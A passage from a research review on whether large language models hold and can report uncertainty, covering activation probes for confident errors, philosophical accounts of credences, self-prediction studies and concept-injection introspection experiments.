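Tan and colleagues recommend combining the two models' activations, which improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every case they tested. Models seem to make different confident errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The larger model's greater knowledge must explain some of that difference, so the overlap between equally capable models could be higher.

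In other studies, activations add little once researchers account for simpler clues. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. For detecting identifiers that didn't exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the detector was already close to perfect. Kazei found that the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over clues in the prompt, a gain within the noise. Kazei argues that a model need not represent correctness, since correctness is a relation between its answer and the world.

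Kazei's point explains why a correctness signal isn't guaranteed, but the probes' results on self-consistent errors suggest that a model can still contain evidence about whether its answer is correct. How much activations add to simple clues depends on the model, the questions and which clues the researchers take into account.

A more demanding test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, activations added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once difficulty was included. But they still contained some information about which attempts at the same question would turn out right.

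Comparing attempts works only if a model sometimes gets the question right, so it misses the errors the model always repeats. Those errors may matter more in reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* turned reasoning on and off in the same models and found that, in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. A high probability for the final answer could even predict success with reasoning off but error with it on.

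### What would reconcile the findings

Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence mostly misses confident errors on new topics, but Tan and colleagues' probes caught some of them on a new set of questions. The difference may be partly due to timing, because Yax and colleagues' models made their predictions before answering, while Tan and colleagues' probes read the activations after the model had written an answer. A specific answer gives the network something to compare with other facts it has learned, and checking an answer can be easier than finding one.

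The training data also differed. Tan and colleagues trained probes on sets where every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, while Yax and colleagues used all kinds of questions. Consistency is a good guide to accuracy across such a mixture, so a model trained on the mixture gains less from learning the weaker clues that distinguish confident errors.

A third possibility is that confident errors have different causes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, true or not. If a scientist's name often appears near "Cambridge", a model might recall that association and answer that the scientist was born there. This would resemble correct recall, so a probe would have little to detect. An error without such an association should look different, even if the model repeats it every time. Activations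 would therefore seem better at detecting mistakes on a set of questions with more errors of the second kind.

The findings are also less contradictory in practice than they look. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a probe separates the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75. If the probe's scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the right answers would catch about 37% of the wrong ones. It would therefore flag 95 right answers and about 19 wrong ones. The activations would contain information about error, but the probe would still miss most of the confident mistakes.

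A decisive experiment would use the same models and questions to compare right and wrong answers that the model gives equally consistently. It would take probe readings before and after each answer, and test the probes on subjects far from their training data. A second model of similar ability would read the same text, to show how much of the signal any reader could get from it. If probes on the first model's activations still predicted errors better, researchers could alter the signal and see whether the model became more likely to withdraw its wrong answers than its right ones.

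## Do these signals amount to genuine uncertainty?

Even a clear success in such an experiment would not settle whether the model is uncertain, because people mean different things by the word. They may mean that the model has degrees of belief, holding some claims more firmly than others. They may mean that it has access to those degrees of belief, so that its reports draw on them. Or they may mean that it feels unsure, as someone does while hesitating over a name. Even a person can have one of these without another. Someone who says they are certain they locked the door, and then walks back to check, has misreported how firmly they believe it.

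The evidence on probabilities, probes and abstention mostly concerns whether models have degrees of belief. Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour, or notice changes to their own activations, concern whether they have access to their own internal states. None of these experiments can test whether a model feels uncertain.

### Does a model have degrees of belief?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about how confident they are, which is possible only if models have degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, and they doubt that the usual methods would measure them correctly.

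The answer depends largely on what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour, while behaviourists hold that it summarises an agent's choices, such as which bets the agent would accept. A behaviourist could count the contract experiment of Barkan and colleagues as direct evidence of credences, since the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. A mentalist would also want to know what inside the network produced those decisions. Keeling and Street take researchers to be mentalists because the researchers present confidence scores as insight into how a model works.

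Token probabilities are an obvious place to look for such a state, but they belong to tokens, while credences concern claims about the world. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Absolutely" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and "No" 0.10. The other 0.08 goes to irrelevant tokens such as "Basingstoke". Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence, and reject all of them:

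| Rule | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | "Absolutely" also means yes |
| Total for all affirmative tokens | 0.70 | Probability given to "Basingstoke" lowers it |
| Affirmative total as a share of affirmative and negative tokens | 0.875 | It ignores "Probably", which also expresses a view of the claim |

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by offering only two options, as Kadavath and colleagues did with "True" and "False". Rewording is harder to deal with. "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" means the same as the original wording but can produce different probabilities, and neither wording is more correct.

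Repeated sampling has a similar weakness, because the experimenter's choice of temperature changes how often each answer appears. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens. This is reasonable for base models but works less well for assistants, since post-training tends to make their probabilities too extreme.

Keeling and Street also object to stated confidence because sampling makes any single report partly random. This is their weakest objection, since an experimenter can average many reports or read the probability of each possible rating directly.

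### Probabilities of text or of facts?

Some sceptics think the search for uncertainty in language models is misguided. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) quotes Murray Shanahan, who writes of a bare language model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". On this view, a probability of 0.7 for "Paris" describes how likely a text is to continue with that word. If the prompt says that a comedian is about to get the capital of France wrong, the probability of "Paris" should fall, even though the capital is still Paris.

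Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because it helped them reproduce. A text predictor might likewise track the truth because much of what people write is true. The reply shows that the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that models track the truth.

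Calibration on factual questions is more direct evidence. Nakkiran and colleagues checked base models' answers against the facts and found good calibration, so the models' probabilities carry information about the world. But if nearly all the relevant text is true, predicting the text is almost the same task as predicting the facts, and we can't tell from good calibration which of the two a model is doing.

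Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail where much of the training text repeats a popular myth. This favours the sceptic's view of base models' outputs. The network could still hold a separate estimate of what is true, which would be useful for prediction because careful and careless writers make different claims about the same facts.

### Four standards for a belief inside the network

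Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in the activations: representations that mark claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to determine what it writes. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet this standard, with over 80% accuracy on common facts, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on negated sentences. The probes were detecting a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

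*Coherence* means that the representation roughly follows the rules of logic and probability, and gives the same result when only the wording changes. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but confidence in the two possibilities should add up to 100%. Stated confidence fails one such test, because models rate an answer higher when the prompt presents it as their own. The claim is the same, so at least one of the ratings can't be the model's credence in it.

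*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space separating true from false statements about cities can differ between positive and negative phrasings. The predictors that Yax and colleagues trained on arithmetic also switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency when the subject changed to medicine. But Herrmann and Levinstein concede that this standard is partly practical. A model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that is hard to read, and a failure of uniformity would then be due more to the available tools than to the model.

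*Use* means that the representation affects the output in the way a belief should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity made it choose the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. The closest real experiment on confidence swapped line-break activations in Gemma, which changed the model's ratings. But a credence should also affect what the model does when being wrong has serious consequences, and the steering evidence on abstention is less clear.

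Gemma's stored confidence thus functions partly as a credence. It most resembles one in how it is used, and its ratings are moderately accurate. The failures of coherence are the strongest reason not to treat the ratings themselves as credences.

### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider?

A model could have credences without having any special access to them, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with the example of hunger. A person can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while other people have to rely on outward signs. Researchers usually test for privileged access in language models by checking whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model with the same evidence can.

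Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about what they would do. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the second character of its output would be "u". The model had to name that character without writing the completion first. The researchers then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new tasks:

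| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't simply reflect which model was more capable. More data didn't remove the advantage, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained on any predictions about the new behaviour.

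Models trained to predict their own behaviour were shown only their single most likely behaviour, but their predictions also reflected how often they would give other answers. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70%. On one such task, Llama's calibration error was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. A different model trained to predict Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3.

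A model can do this without representing its uncertainty as such. Binder and colleagues suggest that it simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. If the simulation produces a spread of animals, the spread of letters follows. Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether a hint or a challenge would change Llama's answer (76.5% against 74.5%).

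Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that self-prediction can succeed because the predicting model resembles the one it predicts. GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, but a close relative of Llama might predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, just by giving its own answers.

To control for this, they tested 21 open models without any special training, some of which differed only in the random values at the start of training. They measured which of two sentences, or two next words, each model gave the higher probability, and also asked the model which was better. If models have privileged access, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

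They found no such advantage. In the grammar experiment, the average correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. This is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary models can report their token probabilities. It less clearly refutes *Looking Inward*, whose models had 30,000 training examples to learn the skill.

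The most relevant version of the test checks whether a model has private information about when it will be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used another model's activations on the same question. Across the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on 75–80% of questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted the other's success.

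On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had a significant advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting its correctness on factual questions, and none in mathematics. The size of this advantage is hard to interpret. A probe of the other model has learned that when that model seems to know the answer, the first model is probably right too. On these questions the opposite is true by design, which makes the probe look worse. The lack of any advantage in mathematics does suggest that selecting questions this way doesn't create a gap by itself, and it makes sense that information about a model's own memory would help most with facts.

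What models say seems to reflect little of this information. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models from major developers whether they could solve particular problems. On factual tasks, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the first was hardly more likely to do better, after accounting for general differences in accuracy. Reasoning models seemed to be an exception in mathematics, but they were trying to solve the problems before replying. Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure and could miss an advantage as small as the one in the activations.

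Results on other kinds of self-knowledge are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as it predicted those on its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19) when both had the same record of that model's past behaviour. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers.

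### Planting a concept in the activations

A more direct test of access is to change an internal state and see whether the model's report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- That influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
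- The model has registered the state internally before describing it.

The last condition is needed because a model can name the right word without detecting it in its own state. If researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" simply because of the stimulation. Lindsey therefore tested whether the model noticed an injected thought at all. He recorded the activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the activations while the model answered. He told the model in the prompt that researchers might do this.

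At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

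Researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. The table gives the highest rates across layers for Qwen and Llama, from Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The Gemma figures come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and use one layer and strength:

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
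|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The false-alarm rates offer limited reassurance. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could still be almost 10%. More importantly, these trials involved no injection, so they can't show whether an injection makes a model say yes to anything. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with questions worded much like the original. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Some layers still showed an effect beyond these biases. But plain unrelated questions, like those in Lindsey's control, revealed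 little bias in Qwen, so Lindsey's control may have missed a similar bias in Claude.

Models that noticed an injection often named the wrong concept. In Qwen, 75% of the wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found largely separate mechanisms for noticing and naming. In Gemma, some features respond to the injection and suppress other features that produce "No" by default, much as "known answer" features suppress refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The base model lacked this circuit and claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

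A model's denial is weak evidence too. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection in the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied noticing anything. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information the model gave about which of nine concepts was present rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the 3.17 needed for perfect identification.

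None of this shows that models have access to their uncertainty, because an injected concept is not a doubt. The line-break experiments on Gemma are more relevant to that question. They meet Lindsey's requirement of a causal link, and the link didn't pass through anything the model had written, because the text stayed the same throughout. It is harder to say whether Gemma registers its confidence as a fact about itself or just converts an internal quantity into a rating.

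### What a numerical self-report measures

Asking about a state may also change it. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested this with happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then removed the question so it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They compared the ratings with probe readings of the same states, taken over the model's previous reply and again at the start of its answer to the question.

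The ratings hardly followed the earlier state. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores fell. Even where a rating had a significant positive association with the earlier probe score, that score explained only 2.0% of the variance in the rating, compared with 13.6% for the probe score at the start of the answer.

Asking the model to rate its state moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of an ordinary reply. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the question shifts the state it asks about. But a question about the length of the previous reply moved the scores just as far. They acknowledge that part of the shift may come from preparing to write a single digit, and that the later probe score may partly reflect the rating itself.

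Steering along the probe directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings do seem to depend on these directions, though not very selectively. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 cases, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant".

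The study didn't include confidence, which may behave differently. In Gemma, information from before the request for a rating did affect the rating. Confidence in an answer can also be checked against whether the answer is right, but there is no comparable check for a model's happiness. The result is still a good reason to take readings both before and after the question, and to check that a confidence rating doesn't track other states equally well.

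### What would count as evidence?

A sceptic who thinks that models only predict text should be swayed by an internal signal that follows the truth where most text is wrong, and that changes the model's decisions across many tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein would also want the signal to be coherent. A behaviourist could ignore the signal and look for consistent choices between bets, though this works only if the model has stable preferences. Other sceptics hold that words mean nothing to a system that cannot perceive the world or does not intend to communicate. No probe could change their minds, because their objection is about what counts as a belief.

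Much of the argument over introspection is also about definitions. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) uses a "lightweight" definition, which counts a self-report as introspection if it draws on the model's internal activity at the time to give insight into the model's workings. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) also requires the process to be more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In that paper's experiments, models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than that of other models.

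Gemma's confidence ratings meet the lightweight definition, since they depend on activations from before the request. Whether they meet the stricter one depends on how well an outsider could judge the same answers. For confident errors, Tan and colleagues found that a probe of a smaller Llama model given Qwen's answers did almost as well as a probe of Qwen. People can accept these results and still disagree about what "introspection" means. The stricter definition is more useful to someone deciding which model to ask, because a model's rating of its own answer adds little if any other model could supply the same rating.

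The experiments would give the same results whether or not any experience accompanied the computation, so they can't show whether a model feels unsure. A model's reports about itself can't show this either, because it learned to describe doubt from people who feel it. Lindsey leaves the question open, and Keeling and Street point out that one can consistently accept that models have credences and deny that they have experiences.
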